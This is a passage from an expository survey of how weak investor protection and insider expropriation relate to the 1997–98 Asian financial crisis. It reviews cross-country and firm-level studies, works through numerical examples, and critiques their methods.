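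Bae and colleagues, like Johnson and colleagues, take the insider's stake as given. Basak, Chabakauri and Yavuz (2018), in *Investor Protection and Asset Prices*, let the controlling shareholder choose his holding over time while he diverts a fraction of the company's output. In their model, better protection leads him to hold less and, when ownership is concentrated enough, makes share returns more volatile. The link between weak protection and bigger price swings is therefore less general than it appears in the one-period model.

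### When investors leave

So far, the fall in R has come from outside. This matches Johnson's later account of how the crisis began. In the San Francisco Fed's *Simon Johnson on Lessons From the Asian Financial Crisis*, he said that overvalued currencies led to large current account deficits, which arise when a country spends more abroad than it earns there, and that these deficits led to the crisis. He said corporate governance played a significant role during the crisis.

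But the insider's stealing can lower the return R further. Friedman and colleagues assume that investors withdraw their support if they see it. A company that loses its credit may have to stop production for lack of materials, or sell equipment at a low price, so each unit of money left in it earns less. The insider responds by taking more, which gives the remaining investors more reason to leave.

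A small addition to the one-period model shows how strong this loop might be. Take α = 0.3 and k = 80, and suppose that R drops from 1.2 to 0.9. The insider raises S from 51.2 to 58.4. Suppose also, for illustration, that every extra unit he takes loses the company enough credit to lower R by 0.01. R then falls further, S rises again, and the process settles at about R = 0.81 and S = 60.7. The loop makes the original drop in R about a third larger, compared with only 6% larger under strong protection (k = 20). If investors were so nervous that each extra unit lowered R by more than about 0.04, the process with k = 80 would not settle short of collapse.

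Investors may also leave a company where nobody has taken more. In Friedman and colleagues' setting, outsiders can roughly observe revenue but not the return on each unit invested. With I = 100, revenue of about 59 could come from a return of 1.2 after the insider has taken 51, or from a return of 0.59 at an honest company. An investor who doesn't know how easily the insider could take money can't tell the two apart and may withdraw from both, which lowers R at the honest company too.

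The order of events can also differ between countries. In Joh's account of Korea, companies were already weak before lenders fled, which is compatible with a loop that started inside the companies. In countries where lenders panicked first, the same loop could have started with them.

### Why insiders sometimes put money in

In both one-period models, the insider has no reason to care whether the company survives. Friedman and colleagues add later periods. Their company owes a fixed debt payment, D, in every period, and if its revenue doesn't cover the payment, it goes bankrupt and the insider loses all later profits and chances to take money. The company's continuation value to him is what he expects to gain from keeping it going rather than ending it.

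This gives him a reason to prop up the company with his own money. The company stays solvent only if R(I − S) is at least D, so the most he can take without making it insolvent is I − D/R. When returns are low, that limit can be zero or negative. If it is negative, he has to put money in to keep the company solvent.

The next table uses I = 100, α = 0.3, k = 20 and D = 70, with a continuation value of 50. Friedman and colleagues treat propping as negative tunneling, so the same cost formula applies when the insider puts money into the firm.

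| R | What he would take with no debt | What he does with debt |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 12.8 | takes 12.8 |
| 0.8 | 15.2 | takes 12.5 |
| 0.7 | 15.8 | takes nothing |
| 0.6 | 16.4 | pays in 16.7 |
| 0.5 | 17.0 | takes 20 and lets the company fail |

At R = 0.6, rescuing the company costs the insider 23.6, including the cost of moving the money, and preserves a future worth 50. He rescues it because this leaves him with 26.4, while taking all he can and leaving would bring him only 10 after costs. At R = 0.5, he would have to pay in 40, at a total cost of 80, so he takes all he can and leaves. Friedman and colleagues call this looting, to distinguish it from the routine stealing that a company can survive.

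So insiders take less than before, or pay in, after a moderate shock to returns, and abandon the company after a very bad one. The point at which they switch depends on the continuation value. If it were 10 instead of 50, this insider would leave rather than pay in anything, and if it were zero, he would take his 20 once R fell below about 0.85. Insiders are more likely to leave if bad years tend to follow one another, because a low R then also reduces the continuation value.

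Friedman and colleagues explain why anyone lent to companies in countries where creditors could not seize collateral. Bankruptcy in Thailand typically took up to ten years, and creditors seem to have recovered very little. But a company that defaulted could not normally borrow again, so having debt to repay committed the owner to rescuing the company after a moderate shock. Outside investors gain from that commitment unless there is a very bad shock. Friedman and colleagues also found that companies with worse governance had more debt, mainly in Asia, although they were not confident that their regressions had isolated the cause.

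Johnson and Friedman wrote both papers, which are in some tension. The earlier one suggests that insiders took more during the Asian crisis. In the later one, written with Mitton, they choose the same crisis as the time when the incentive to prop should have been strongest, and note that relatively few Asian companies collapsed or were looted outright. Both can be true if owners rescued companies with a future and drained others, but then we can't tell from theory alone whether the crisis increased or reduced expropriation on average.

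Friedman and colleagues cite Russia as an example of looting. After the August 1998 devaluation, most bank and company failures there involved owners who took everything, leaving nothing for creditors or minority shareholders. Propping is harder to document because it can be done as quietly as tunneling, and the people who benefit have no reason to complain.

The known cases also don't fit the model neatly. Thailand's CP Group sold supermarkets, most of a discount-store chain and its stakes in a Shanghai motorcycle maker and a Chinese brewery, apparently to raise cash for its listed Thai companies. Indonesia's Salim group sold private assets in the Netherlands to rescue listed companies in Indonesia and the Philippines, which fits the definition of propping. But it also moved money from a listed Hong Kong company into a listed Indonesian one, and some of the Hong Kong company's minority shareholders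 feared that they were paying for the rescue, which would have made the transfer tunneling from their company.

The clearest case of an owner using his own wealth came in the summer of 1999, when the carmaker Samsung Motors was close to bankruptcy. Lee Kun Hee, the head of the family that controlled the Samsung group, gave some of his personal fortune to pay off the carmaker's debts. The money went first to creditors, not to outside shareholders, and he may have cared less about Samsung Motors' future profits than about whether banks would keep lending to the rest of the group.

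## Did countries with weaker investor protection suffer larger falls?

If insiders take more in bad times wherever the law lets them, countries with weak investor protection should have suffered larger falls in 1997 and 1998. Johnson and colleagues examined what best explained how far currencies and stock markets fell in emerging markets open to foreign capital. Measures of corporate governance, the rules and practices that govern how firms treat their investors, explained both declines better than standard macroeconomic measures did. The effectiveness of protection for minority shareholders explained them particularly well.

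Expropriation can affect a currency because a foreign investor who sells shares in Jakarta receives rupiah and exchanges them for dollars. If many investors leave at once because they expect insiders to take their money, share prices and the currency fall together. A weaker currency makes dollar debts harder to repay, which lowers expected returns further.

Claessens and Fan give a more specific summary of the finding. In countries with weaker protection, net capital inflows responded more strongly to events that damaged investors' confidence. One simple way to write this is:

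loss of capital = b × bad news + c × bad news × weakness of protection

Here b is the loss a country would suffer from a given amount of bad news even with perfect protection, and c is the additional loss for each unit of weakness. Without bad news, both terms are zero and weak protection does no visible harm. A country with poor courts could therefore grow for decades and then lose far more than its neighbours when a shock came.

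Johnson and Shleifer (2004) restated the result more cautiously in *Privatization and Corporate Governance*, writing that governance explained the falls at least as convincingly as "any or all of the usual macroeconomic arguments". Both versions concern how closely governance scores match the size of the falls. Neither outcome measures what insiders took, so the rise in expropriation is inferred from the pattern across countries.

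### Scoring a country's investor protection

Much of the research on investor protection builds on an index that La Porta and colleagues published in 1998. Johnson and Shleifer describe how it works. A country gets one point for each of these features of its company law:

- Shareholders can vote by mail.
- Shareholders do not have to give up trading their shares for a period before a general meeting in order to vote.
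- Shareholders can concentrate their votes on one candidate for the board, so that a minority can elect at least one director.
- Shareholders who feel oppressed by the board can sue or get some other relief.
- Existing shareholders have the first right to buy new shares, which stops insiders from issuing cheap shares to themselves.
- Owners of a fairly small stake can call an extraordinary meeting.

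The highest score among the 49 countries in the sample was 5. Countries with English-style common law averaged 4, and those with French-style civil law averaged 2.33. The index covers only what the law provides. La Porta and colleagues also used ratings of how well the courts worked, on a scale from 1 to 10, which averaged 8.15 for the common-law countries and 6.56 for the French civil-law countries.

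The difference between rights and enforcement matters because poor countries might have larger crises for reasons unrelated to shareholder protection. Comparing countries by their written rights avoids this problem, since La Porta and colleagues found no association between the index of these rights and a country's level of development. But Johnson and colleagues stress how effective the protection was, and effective protection is more common in rich countries. Ananchotikul and Eichengreen (2007), in *Corporate Governance Reform in Emerging Markets*, scored what firms did in practice in 41 countries, and the scores rose with income per person. The link with income disappeared when they accounted for other national characteristics, except within Asia.

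Corruption poses a similar problem. Johnson and Shleifer report that civil-law countries, where shareholder rights are weaker on average, also tend to have more corruption and less effective government. Such a country may supervise its banks badly too. If its currency collapses, it is hard to tell from a comparison of countries whether investors feared the controlling families, the banks or the government.

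When Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues controlled for countries' institutions in *Institutional Causes, Macroeconomic Symptoms* (2002), they found that macroeconomic policies had only a minor effect on economic volatility and crises. They suggested that bad policies were more often symptoms of weak institutions than the main cause of instability. This supports the case against a purely macroeconomic account of the Asian crisis, but it also makes expropriation less distinctive as an explanation, because they concluded that weak institutions cause volatility through several channels. Insiders taking money from shareholders could be only one of them.

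Scores based on opinion can also be skewed by what raters know about a country's economy. After an economy collapses, a rater may decide that the country's governance must have been poor. Ratings from before the crisis avoid this bias but may have the opposite one, since a long boom can make bad governance look harmless. That would make the link between weak governance and large falls harder to find.

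Different scores can also rank the same countries very differently. Ananchotikul and Eichengreen cite a study of Asian economies in which countries with better rules tended to rank lower on investors' views of actual practice. A researcher who used only the rules could therefore reach nearly the opposite conclusion from one who asked investors.

### A small sample and one large fall

Friedman and colleagues describe the 25 emerging markets rated by the broker Credit Lyonnais Securities Asia as the set of developing countries open to capital flows, so a study of how the crisis affected such countries can't have many more observations. With 25 countries, a correlation must reach about 0.4 to be distinguishable from zero at the usual 5% level. Several macroeconomic measures may also move together, so a few unusual countries can determine which measure seems to explain the falls best.

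The falls in East Asia were also partly one event, because lenders who had lost money in Thailand withdrew from other countries that looked similar. Counting each country as a separate case therefore makes the evidence seem stronger than it is.

The five crisis countries are too few to test the theory, but they show how much a single country can affect the result. The next table uses the concentration of family ownership as a rough proxy for weak investor protection, because ownership tends to be more concentrated where legal institutions are weak. The 1996 ownership figures appear in Glen and Singh's *Corporate Governance, Competition, and Finance* (2005), which criticises the idea that Asian business practices caused the crisis. The currency figures are from Japan's Ministry of Finance.

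| Economy | Top 15 families' share of listed corporate assets | Those families' listed assets relative to GDP | Fall of currency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 61.7% | 21.5% | 81.2% |
| Philippines | 55.1% | 46.7% | 41.5% |
| Thailand | 53.3% | 39.3% | 55.5% |
| South Korea | 38.4% | 12.9% | 54.9% |
| Malaysia | 28.3% | 76.2% | 46.4% |

The families' share of listed assets has a correlation of 0.53 with the fall of the currency. In a straight line fitted to the five countries, each extra percentage point of family share is associated with a currency fall 0.59 percentage points larger. The families' share was 33.4 points higher in Indonesia than in Malaysia, so the line predicts that the rupiah would fall about 20 points further than the ringgit, but it fell 35 points further.

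Leaving out Indonesia reduces the correlation from 0.53 to −0.06, so the apparent relationship depends entirely on one country. The crisis also brought down Indonesia's president, and fear of disorder probably drove out some money that would have stayed under a stable government. A sample of 25 is less sensitive to any one country than a sample of five, but a fall as large as Indonesia's can still strongly influence the result.

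Glen and Singh object to the same ownership figures for a different reason. They say that dividing families' holdings by total listed assets shows more concentrated family control in the four countries they count as crisis-affected (Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand) than in the other five economies in the data. Dividing by GDP, which they consider the better measure, removes the pattern. Among the five countries in the table, dividing by GDP reverses the correlation, to −0.58.

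Glen and Singh make a weak case for measuring family holdings against GDP. They worry that families' share of listed assets may reflect how developed a country's stock market is, but dividing by GDP makes that problem worse. By their own figures, Malaysia's listed assets were about 2.7 times its GDP, while Indonesia's were only about a third. Malaysian families therefore look dominant on the GDP measure mainly because Malaysia's listed assets were so large relative to its GDP. Glen and Singh also count the Philippines as a non-crisis country, although the peso lost more than 40% of its value. They are right that the evidence linking family concentration to the crisis is fragile, but family concentration and investor protection are different things.

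### Good laws in Malaysia

Malaysia inherited much of its company law from Britain, and its written shareholder rights scored well. Its stock index still fell 55.7% up to May 1998, the largest fall among the five crisis countries.

UEM's purchase of Renong shares suggests why those rights gave investors less protection than they seemed to. Malaysian law let oppressed minority shareholders sue, which raises a country's score on the index, but a lawsuit was expensive for people who had just lost money. The takeover rules protected small investors only when officials chose to apply them.

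Company accounts had a similar weakness. Claessens and Fan describe a study by Ball and colleagues, which found that the profits reported by listed companies in Hong Kong, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand generally lacked transparency, even though accounting standards there were relatively high. Ball and colleagues argued that a company's incentive to report accurately matters more than the standard it is supposed to follow. A controlling family that is moving money between its companies has little reason to make its accounts clear.

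Johnson and Shleifer suggest that good laws may also fail in a crisis because a government that promised to protect investors may prefer to protect entrepreneurs in a sharp downturn. They offer this as one interpretation of events in Malaysia. In the one-period model, the strength of protection stays the same while the expected return falls. If officials also stop enforcing the rules, insiders have two reasons to take more, and a governance score from before the crisis will understate the risk to investors.

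A good regulator can make a large difference even where courts are weak. Johnson and Shleifer compare Poland with the Czech Republic after both privatised state companies. Poland's company law protected investors better, but the design and enforcement of its securities law mattered more. Poland had a strong, independent stock-market regulator and developed a working stock market despite its weak courts. In the Czech Republic, managers of newly privatised firms conspired with investment fund managers to strip the firms' assets. An index of company law would leave out most of this difference, and a rating of the courts might too.

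Malaysia is therefore evidence against any theory that written rights alone limit the damage. It fits a theory based on enforcement, but only if researchers had reason to rate Malaysian enforcement as weak before the crisis. If they lower their rating after seeing the fall, the theory can explain any outcome.

### Panic and short-term debt

Foreign lenders can cause a financial crisis even if insiders take nothing from investors. Suppose a country's banks and companies owe foreigners $150 billion within a year, and its central bank holds $100 billion in reserves. If lenders renew their loans as usual, the debts cause no trouble. But if each lender expects the others to leave, it should demand repayment immediately, because the reserves cover only the first $100 billion of claims. Lenders who fear a default can therefore cause one by trying to get out first. If reserves were $150 billion,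 they would have no reason to rush.

Steven Radelet and Jeffrey Sachs are the best-known advocates of this account of the Asian crisis. It implies that the size of a country's fall should depend on its short-term foreign debt relative to its reserves, and that the fall should stop when lenders agree to wait for repayment.

South Korea fits the second prediction well, since the won reached its low the day before American banks agreed to roll over their short-term loans, and Korean courts and company boards could not have improved overnight. But Korean shares had barely recovered by May, so the end of the run helped the currency much more than the stock market. Investors in shares may have feared what controlling families would do or expected a deep recession.

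Giancarlo Corsetti, Paolo Pesenti and Nouriel Roubini put more weight on problems from before lenders left, such as large current account deficits and banks full of bad loans. On this view, many lenders were right to leave. Some Korean business groups failed before July 1997, which supports this view in Korea's case.

The two accounts differ on whether borrowers could have repaid if everyone had stayed calm. If so, an emergency loan large enough to reassure lenders would have prevented most of the damage; otherwise, it would mainly have let the first lenders leave without a loss.

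The governance account is easier to combine with either of them. Investors who doubt that a firm will treat them fairly have more reason to pull out at the first bad news, so weak protection could make a panic more likely or more severe. It can also lead to the heavy debts that make a panic possible. Friedman and colleagues compared 447 firms in emerging markets and found that a governance rating 10 points higher, on a 100-point scale, was associated with debt lower by 2.3% of assets. Before the crisis, Asian firms listed on a major American exchange had debt ratios 8 percentage points lower than similar firms that were not.

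These relationships make it difficult to separate the effects of governance and debt. Researchers who do not control for debt may attribute to bad governance some damage that debt would have caused anyway, but controlling for it removes any part of the governance effect that works by making firms borrow more. The links are also fairly modest. A rating 10 points lower is associated with only 2.3 points more debt, so a country would need much worse governance before the extra borrowing alone could explain a collapse.

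### Could governance have caused the crisis?

Many officials made a larger claim than Johnson and colleagues did, which Glen and Singh trace to the leading American policymakers Alan Greenspan and Larry Summers and to the International Monetary Fund (IMF). In this account, Asian companies could borrow too easily and nobody made them care about profits, so they built more factories than the world needed. Returns fell, then share prices, and banks with weak balance sheets failed. Investors then realised how little they knew about the companies and withdrew.

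This account relies on wasteful investment. An owner who builds a useless steel mill hurts his outside shareholders but does not necessarily take anything from them. Evidence of overinvestment therefore supports the officials' account but does not show that expropriation rose when returns fell.

Glen and Singh have several objections to the officials' account. The same institutions had produced three decades of outstanding growth, so they could hardly have been as defective as the officials suggested. India and China avoided the crisis, even though India had worse economic fundamentals than the affected countries, and Indian companies had more debt relative to equity than companies in Thailand or Indonesia. Family control was also common in Europe without producing Asian-style crises. They note that one family, the Wallenbergs, is believed to control 60% of Sweden's industrial assets.

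The objection about growth is weaker against Johnson and colleagues, who argue that weak protection makes a shock worse. That is compatible with a long boom before the shock. Johnson and Shleifer point out that managers may willingly treat shareholders well while the economy is growing fast, so their behavior then is no guide to how they will behave in a downturn. The Swedish example is also only weak evidence against the argument, because a family can control a great deal of industry without taking from outside shareholders if it expects courts and regulators to prevent it from doing so.

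Glen and Singh think India and China escaped the crisis mainly because they had not opened themselves as fully to international capital flows. If foreign investors could not leave quickly, a loss of confidence could not turn into a run, however insiders behaved. A comparison of only open countries cannot show this effect, because they all have the same exposure. Weak protection may therefore explain why some open countries fell further than others, even if their openness is the reason they had a crisis at all.

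Glen and Singh also make a convincing point about timing. Corporate governance in the mid-1990s was much the same as it had been for decades, so it can't explain why the crisis came in 1997, though it could still have affected how much damage the crisis did. Several governments, however, had recently liberalised their financial systems. In South Korea and Thailand, the state stopped coordinating private investment as it had during the earlier boom, and no new supervisor took over that role. Glen and Singh note that the IMF does not necessarily dispute that premature liberalisation was a main cause, since it too emphasised that the affected countries lacked adequate financial supervision.

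A better test would compare countries with similar short-term debts, reserves and openness but different levels of enforcement. Few of the about 25 emerging markets allow such a comparison, and fewer still after excluding those that fell mainly because a neighbour had. Johnson and Shleifer cite two studies that extend the argument to four decades of exchange-rate crises and swings in output, with similar results. The longer record makes it less likely that one episode drives the findings, but it does not isolate expropriation, because countries with weak shareholder protection also tend to have other weak institutions.

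### What has changed since the crisis

After the crisis, the IMF, the World Bank and others pressed Asian governments to improve corporate governance. Australia's foreign affairs department, DFAT, said tougher regulation and stronger market forces were slowly moving East Asian business from personal relationships towards rules.

Ananchotikul and Eichengreen measured the change by extending to 2005 a score of company practice that had covered 1994 to 2003. The score combines how many of 40 important accounting items the largest manufacturers disclose, how much managers smooth reported profits, and how closely the share prices of different companies move together. Prices that move together may indicate that investors know little about individual firms.

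Asia's average score improved little before 1998 and faster afterwards. It improved most in Hong Kong, Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and the Philippines, while Indonesia's score hardly improved and China's got worse. Indonesia's accounting bodies had issued more than 50 standards compatible with international practice. Yet in the latest year, no Indonesian firm in the sample reported certain relevant items, such as research spending or foreign currency gains or losses.

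Part of the measured improvement may come from the end of the crisis. Share prices move together when a shock hits every company, as in 1997 and 1998, and more independently once it passes. Ananchotikul and Eichengreen acknowledge that common shocks can affect the measure. They also note that a count of disclosed items doesn't show whether the information is accurate.

Crises and IMF programmes seemed to make little difference to a country's score. Countries scored higher if they had stable governments, a common-law tradition and larger past inflows of foreign capital. In Asia, scores were lower where banks lent more and where there were more large enterprises. Ananchotikul and Eichengreen suggest that wealthy families who control large business groups use their political connections to resist reform. The people who could take the most from minority shareholders may therefore have the most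 influence over the rules.

Reform was still incomplete almost two decades after the crisis. The IMF's *Corporate Governance, Investor Protection, and Financial Stability in Emerging Markets* (2016) advised most emerging markets to keep strengthening the rights of outside investors, especially minority shareholders. It also advised many countries to bring their disclosure rules up to international standards, and suggested that more independent boards would help.

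South Korea amended its Commercial Act in 2025 and 2026, extending directors' duties to shareholders as well as to the company. The change matters most in deals between companies in the same group. Suppose two companies in the same chaebol merge on terms that give one company's shareholders too small a stake in the combined firm. The merger leaves the companies' assets intact, so directors who owe a duty only to the company can argue that they have not harmed it. Shareholders who received too little have a much better case if the directors also owe a duty to them.

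## Did firms with more exposed minority shareholders fall further?

Most studies found that firms with more exposed minority shareholders fell further. In the best-known study, share returns during the crisis were 10 to 20 percentage points lower at firms whose managers held a large share of the votes but a smaller claim on profits. Other studies found larger falls at firms with poor disclosure or no large outside owner. But the evidence from profits is weaker than the evidence from share prices, and one of the main studies found no significant effect from the gap between managers' votes and their claim on profits.

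### Why compare firms within one country?

Any two firms listed in Jakarta faced the same currency collapse, the same courts and the same political unrest. If one lost much more of its value than the other, the cause must be a difference between them.

Pooling firms from different countries can badly exaggerate the effect of exposure. Suppose countries A and B have 100 firms each. In A, which has the worse crisis, firms with exposed minority shareholders lose 70% of their value and the others lose 60%. In B the losses are 50% and 40%. Exposed firms lose 10 points more than the others in both countries. But if 80 of A's firms are exposed and only 20 of B's, the average exposed firm in the whole sample loses 66% and the average other firm 44%. The gap is now 22 points, and 12 of them arise because most of the exposed firms are in A, where the crisis was worse.

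To avoid this, researchers give each country its own constant in the regression, so that they in effect measure each firm against others in its country:

loss of value = country constant + b × exposure + other differences between firms

The constant absorbs anything that affected all of a country's firms equally, including any increase in expropriation that was the same at every firm. So b measures only how much further the more exposed firms fell than others in the same country, and a small b would not prove that insiders behaved well.

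The method also doesn't remove the effects of national shocks that hit firms unequally. A devaluation can ruin a firm with dollar debts and help an exporter in the same country. Hanazaki and Liu (2003), in *The Asian Crisis and Corporate Governance*, found that profitability generally varied more between firms in the same country after 1997 than before, especially in Indonesia, South Korea and Thailand. Governance was only one of the differences between firms that could explain this variation.

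Firm size also complicates the comparison. Kim and Lee (2003), in *Agency problems and performance of Korean companies during the Asian financial crisis*, followed 590 non-financial firms listed in Seoul, of which 135 belonged to the thirty largest chaebol. From May 1997 to April 1998, chaebol firms' shares lost 52% on average, against 58% for the rest, even though minority shareholders should have been at greater risk in chaebol firms. The chaebol firms were much larger, and large firms generally did better. The Korean index, which gives large firms more weight, fell only 40%.

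The comparison also depends on the starting date. In the year before May 1997, when several chaebol had already defaulted, chaebol shares lost 16% on average while independent firms' shares gained 31%. Over that year and the next, 100 won in a typical chaebol firm became roughly 40 won, and 100 won in a typical independent firm became about 55. A study that started in mid-1997 would therefore show chaebol shares doing slightly better, although they did worse over the two years.

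### The wedge and the fall in value

Michael Lemmon and Karl Lins ran the most direct test of the expropriation theory in *Ownership Structure, Corporate Governance, And Firm Value*, which uses 800 firms in eight East Asian countries. They treated the crisis as a shock that worsened firms' investment opportunities and so gave controlling shareholders more reason to take money from minority shareholders. They expected firms to suffer most if their managers had the power to take it and would bear a reduced share of the resulting loss.

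The 2001 working paper reports that returns at the most exposed firms were about 9% a year lower than at other firms, while the version published in 2003 gives a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points for the crisis period. Some of the difference may arise because the first figure is annual, since 9% a year comes to about 11% over fifteen months, but the upper end of the published range is clearly larger. The published figure is better to cite because it went through peer review.

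If other firms' shares lost half their value, a gap of this size would have left an investor who had put 100 into an exposed firm with 30 to 40 instead of 50.

The working paper also reports that Tobin's Q fell 12% more at exposed firms. Q moves less than the share price because it counts a firm's debts as well as its shares. For example, a firm with assets of 100, debts of 60 and shares worth 60 has a Q of 1.2. If the shares halve, Q falls only to 0.9. For Q to be another 12% lower, at 0.79, the shares would have to fall to 19, a loss of 68% instead of 50%. With these made-up but fairly ordinary numbers, the result for Q implies a gap in returns of 18 points, which is within the published range.

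Lemmon and Lins controlled for country, industry and proxies for risk. Risk matters because shares that usually swing more than the market would be expected to fall further in a crash, even if the firm's managers were honest.

They found no evidence that, in the years before the crisis, firms with a wedge were changing in value differently from firms without one. This makes it unlikely that the exposed firms were already in steady decline when the crisis began. It doesn't rule out a weakness that matters only in a crisis, such as a large dollar debt.

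This pre-crisis result is compatible with the discount that Claessens and colleagues found at firms with a wide wedge at the end of 1996. They measured the level of value at one date, while Lemmon and Lins measured how it changed. A firm can sell for 5% less than a similar firm year after year while both gain value at the same rate. Together, the two results suggest that investors had allowed for some expropriation before 1997 and for more once the crisis began.

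Obata (2003), in *Pyramid Business Groups in East Asia*, disagrees about the level of firm value, finding that pyramid ownership had no effect on the value of East Asian firms that were not in distress in the 1990s. Obata suggests that this may be why outsiders were willing to buy shares in companies at the bottom of a pyramid before the crisis. If that is right, investors had not already discounted these firms, so they had to mark them down more when the crisis came.

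Johnson and colleagues' one-period model implies slightly smaller percentage falls where insiders hold small stakes, while Bae and colleagues' model implies larger ones. Lemmon and Lins's finding of larger falls at exposed firms fits Bae and colleagues' model better, though a wide wedge is not quite the same as a small stake.

### How much of a country's fall could this explain?

The effect seems too small to explain most of the collapse in share prices. In Indonesia, 64% of firms with a controlling shareholder had some wedge. If each lost an extra 10 to 20 points, the average loss would rise by about 6 to 13 points, compared with a 53% fall in the Jakarta index. In Thailand, only 16% of such firms had a wedge, so the same calculation gives 2 to 3 points, compared with a 36% fall.

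Even these figures are probably too high, because Lemmon and Lins found the gap at firms whose managers also had a high level of control, a narrower group than all firms with a wedge. But the calculation also leaves out any expropriation common to all firms, since the country constant absorbs it. If insiders also took money from minority shareholders at Thai firms without pyramids, this method would not detect it.

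### Disclosure, outside owners and diversification

The wedge measures an insider's motive to take money. How easily he can take it depends on what outsiders can see and whether anyone can object. In *A Cross-Firm Analysis of the Impact of Corporate Governance*, Mitton (2002) tested how several such differences were related to share returns from June 1997 to August 1998, using 398 firms from Indonesia, South Korea, Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand.

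Mitton found significantly better returns among firms with either of two signs of good disclosure. The first was an American depositary receipt, a certificate through which investors can buy a foreign company's shares in the United States. Companies with these receipts often have to publish more information than their home market requires. The second was an auditor from the Big Six, the six largest international accounting firms at the time.

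However, these firms were not a random selection. Firms with American listings are likely to be larger than other local firms and better known to foreign lenders. Friedman and colleagues found that Asian firms listed on a major American exchange had less debt before the crisis, which would have protected them even if their insiders were no more honest than those at other firms. A family that plans to take money from its firm may also avoid hiring a strict auditor. In that case, firms with strict auditors could be more trustworthy even if the auditors prevented nothing.

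Returns were also better where outside ownership was more concentrated. An investor with 1% of a company gains little by fighting an unfair deal, because he pays the full cost of a lawsuit and recovers 1% of the money. An investor with 15% has much more reason to fight, and enough votes to make trouble for management. Claessens and Fan describe a study by Lins of 1,433 firms in 18 emerging markets, which found something similar in ordinary times. Firms with large shareholders outside the management were worth more, and the difference was greater in countries with weak shareholder protection, as one would expect if large outside owners partly substitute for courts.

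Finally, firms that concentrated on one line of business did better than diversified ones. A company with many divisions has more internal deals in which insiders can hide transfers to themselves. But diversified firms might also have done badly because their managers had spent years supporting weak divisions, which is wasteful but isn't expropriation.

Mitton concluded that a firm can give its minority shareholders some protection when the law does not. His results for insiders' own holdings give the theory less support. Kim and Lee report that he found no significant relation between returns and managers' ownership stakes. According to Hanazaki and Liu, he also found no significant effect of the gap between control rights and cash-flow rights in an earlier version of the paper.

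That last result is difficult to reconcile with Lemmon and Lins's, because the two studies cover the same crisis and many of the same markets. Differences between the samples may be part of the reason. Mitton's firms were all among the largest and most heavily traded in their countries, with foreign investors and analysts watching them, and 144 of the 398 were Korean. He also had half as many firms, which would make his margins of error about 1.4 times as large, other things equal, so he might have missed a real gap of 10 points. Lemmon and Lins also combined a wedge with a high level of managerial control, and a wedge may do little harm when a manager has too few votes to control decisions. Still, the finding is less secure if it depends on how researchers define exposure.

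### Korean firms during the crisis

South Korea is the best country for a single-country study because it had hundreds of listed firms and fairly detailed ownership records. Comparing only Korean firms also avoids the problem that a 20% stake may give an owner more power in one legal system than in another.

In *Corporate governance and firm value*, Baek, Kang and Park (2004) found that Korean firms lost less of their value in the crisis if unaffiliated foreign investors held large stakes or if the firms disclosed more. Firms whose controlling shareholders had more votes than cash-flow rights lost more. These results match Mitton's on disclosure and outside owners, and Lemmon and Lins's on the gap between votes and cash-flow rights.

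They also found that chaebol firms with concentrated family ownership suffered larger falls. This doesn't fit the simplest version of the theory, in which a family takes less from a firm when it has more of its own money invested there. One possible explanation is that a larger stake also gives the family more votes, making it harder to remove, and that within a chaebol this effect was stronger. If so, the size of a family's stake is a poor guide to risk unless one also knows what else the family owns.

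They also found that firms with alternative sources of outside finance lost less, while those that borrowed more from their main bank lost more. When banks are failing, a firm that depends on one is in danger no matter how its owners behave.

Kim and Lee studied share returns from May 1997 to August 1998 and return on assets, which is profit as a percentage of a firm's assets. Their data include firms that left the exchange during 1997, so the results are not distorted by the disappearance of the worst cases. Large shareholdings by owners who could monitor the controlling family helped explain returns at chaebol firms but not at independent ones. At independent firms, long-term debt explained more. This pattern makes sense if minority shareholders mostly had to fear the controlling family at chaebol firms and bankruptcy at independent ones.

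The same ownership measures explained return on assets less well. If controlling shareholders were draining the exposed firms, profits there should have been lower, as well as share prices. Kim and Lee suggest instead that investors pay more attention to governance in a crisis, which would lower prices even if insiders took no more than before. Profits in those years were also extremely erratic, with an average return on assets of about −9% for 1998, so a real effect would have been hard to detect. A family can also take from a firm without reducing that year's profits, for example by having it overpay for another affiliate's shares. The weaker result for profits is therefore only weak evidence against expropriation.

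### Profits in good years and bad

In her 2003 article, Joh found that a wide wedge hurt profits more in years of slow growth. According to Claessens and Fan, the article covers about 5,800 public and private Korean firms and uses data from before the crisis. A currency crash therefore cannot explain the result, at least for the years before 1997. But Joh's figures on listed firms cover only 1993 to 1997, and if the larger sample covers the same years, the comparison of good and bad years uses only five annual growth rates. Anything else that changed in the slow years, such as the availability of bank loans, could produce the same pattern.

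In a related 2004 chapter, Joh reports that profits at the listed firms were higher by about 0.5% of sales for each extra ten percentage points that the controlling family owned. Firms in the seventy largest chaebol earned 1.3% to 1.6% of sales less than similar independent firms. Both effects are larger than the one she found for the wedge, about 0.2% of sales for each ten points.

Joh's measure of the wedge in that chapter is also unusual. She adds the shares held by institutions and by other companies in the group, then subtracts the family's own shares. Suppose group companies hold 30% of two firms, and the family directly owns 10% of one and 25% of the other. Ignoring the family's indirect claims, the usual wedge is 30 points in both firms, because the family's votes exceed its cash-flow rights by the 30% that the group holds. Joh's measure is 20 for the first firm and 5 for the second.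 Because it falls as the family's stake rises, it would be associated with lower profits even if a larger family stake raised profits and the wedge had no effect. The chapter is therefore better evidence that family ownership was associated with higher profits than that the wedge lowered them.

Hanazaki and Liu seem to provide the missing evidence on profits before, during and after the crisis. They followed firms in the five crisis countries from 1994 to 2000, using ownership data from 1995 and 1996. Neither the controlling shareholder's votes nor the wedge was generally associated with lower profits before the crisis, but both were after 1997. The change for votes appeared in every country and mostly lasted until 2000. The change for the wedge was clear in return on assets, though in Korea it did not appear in return on equity or profit margins.

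The method has a serious problem, though. The printed equation gives votes a separate coefficient for each year but has no term for the year itself. Suppose that profits at every firm fell from 5% of assets to −5%, regardless of who controlled it. Without a year term, the coefficients on votes would absorb this general fall. With average voting rights of around 30%, it would look as if each percentage point of votes had begun to reduce a firm's profit by about 0.3 points, when votes in fact made no difference. The same applies to the wedge, because they tested it only on firms that had one. Unless they included year terms that the printed equation omits, much of their result could simply reflect the recession.

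The sample also includes only firms with enough data for all seven years. This excludes any firm whose owners had taken all its assets by 1998, which probably biases the results in the other direction. There is no way to calculate how much the two biases offset each other.

### Thailand, and families that choose what to own

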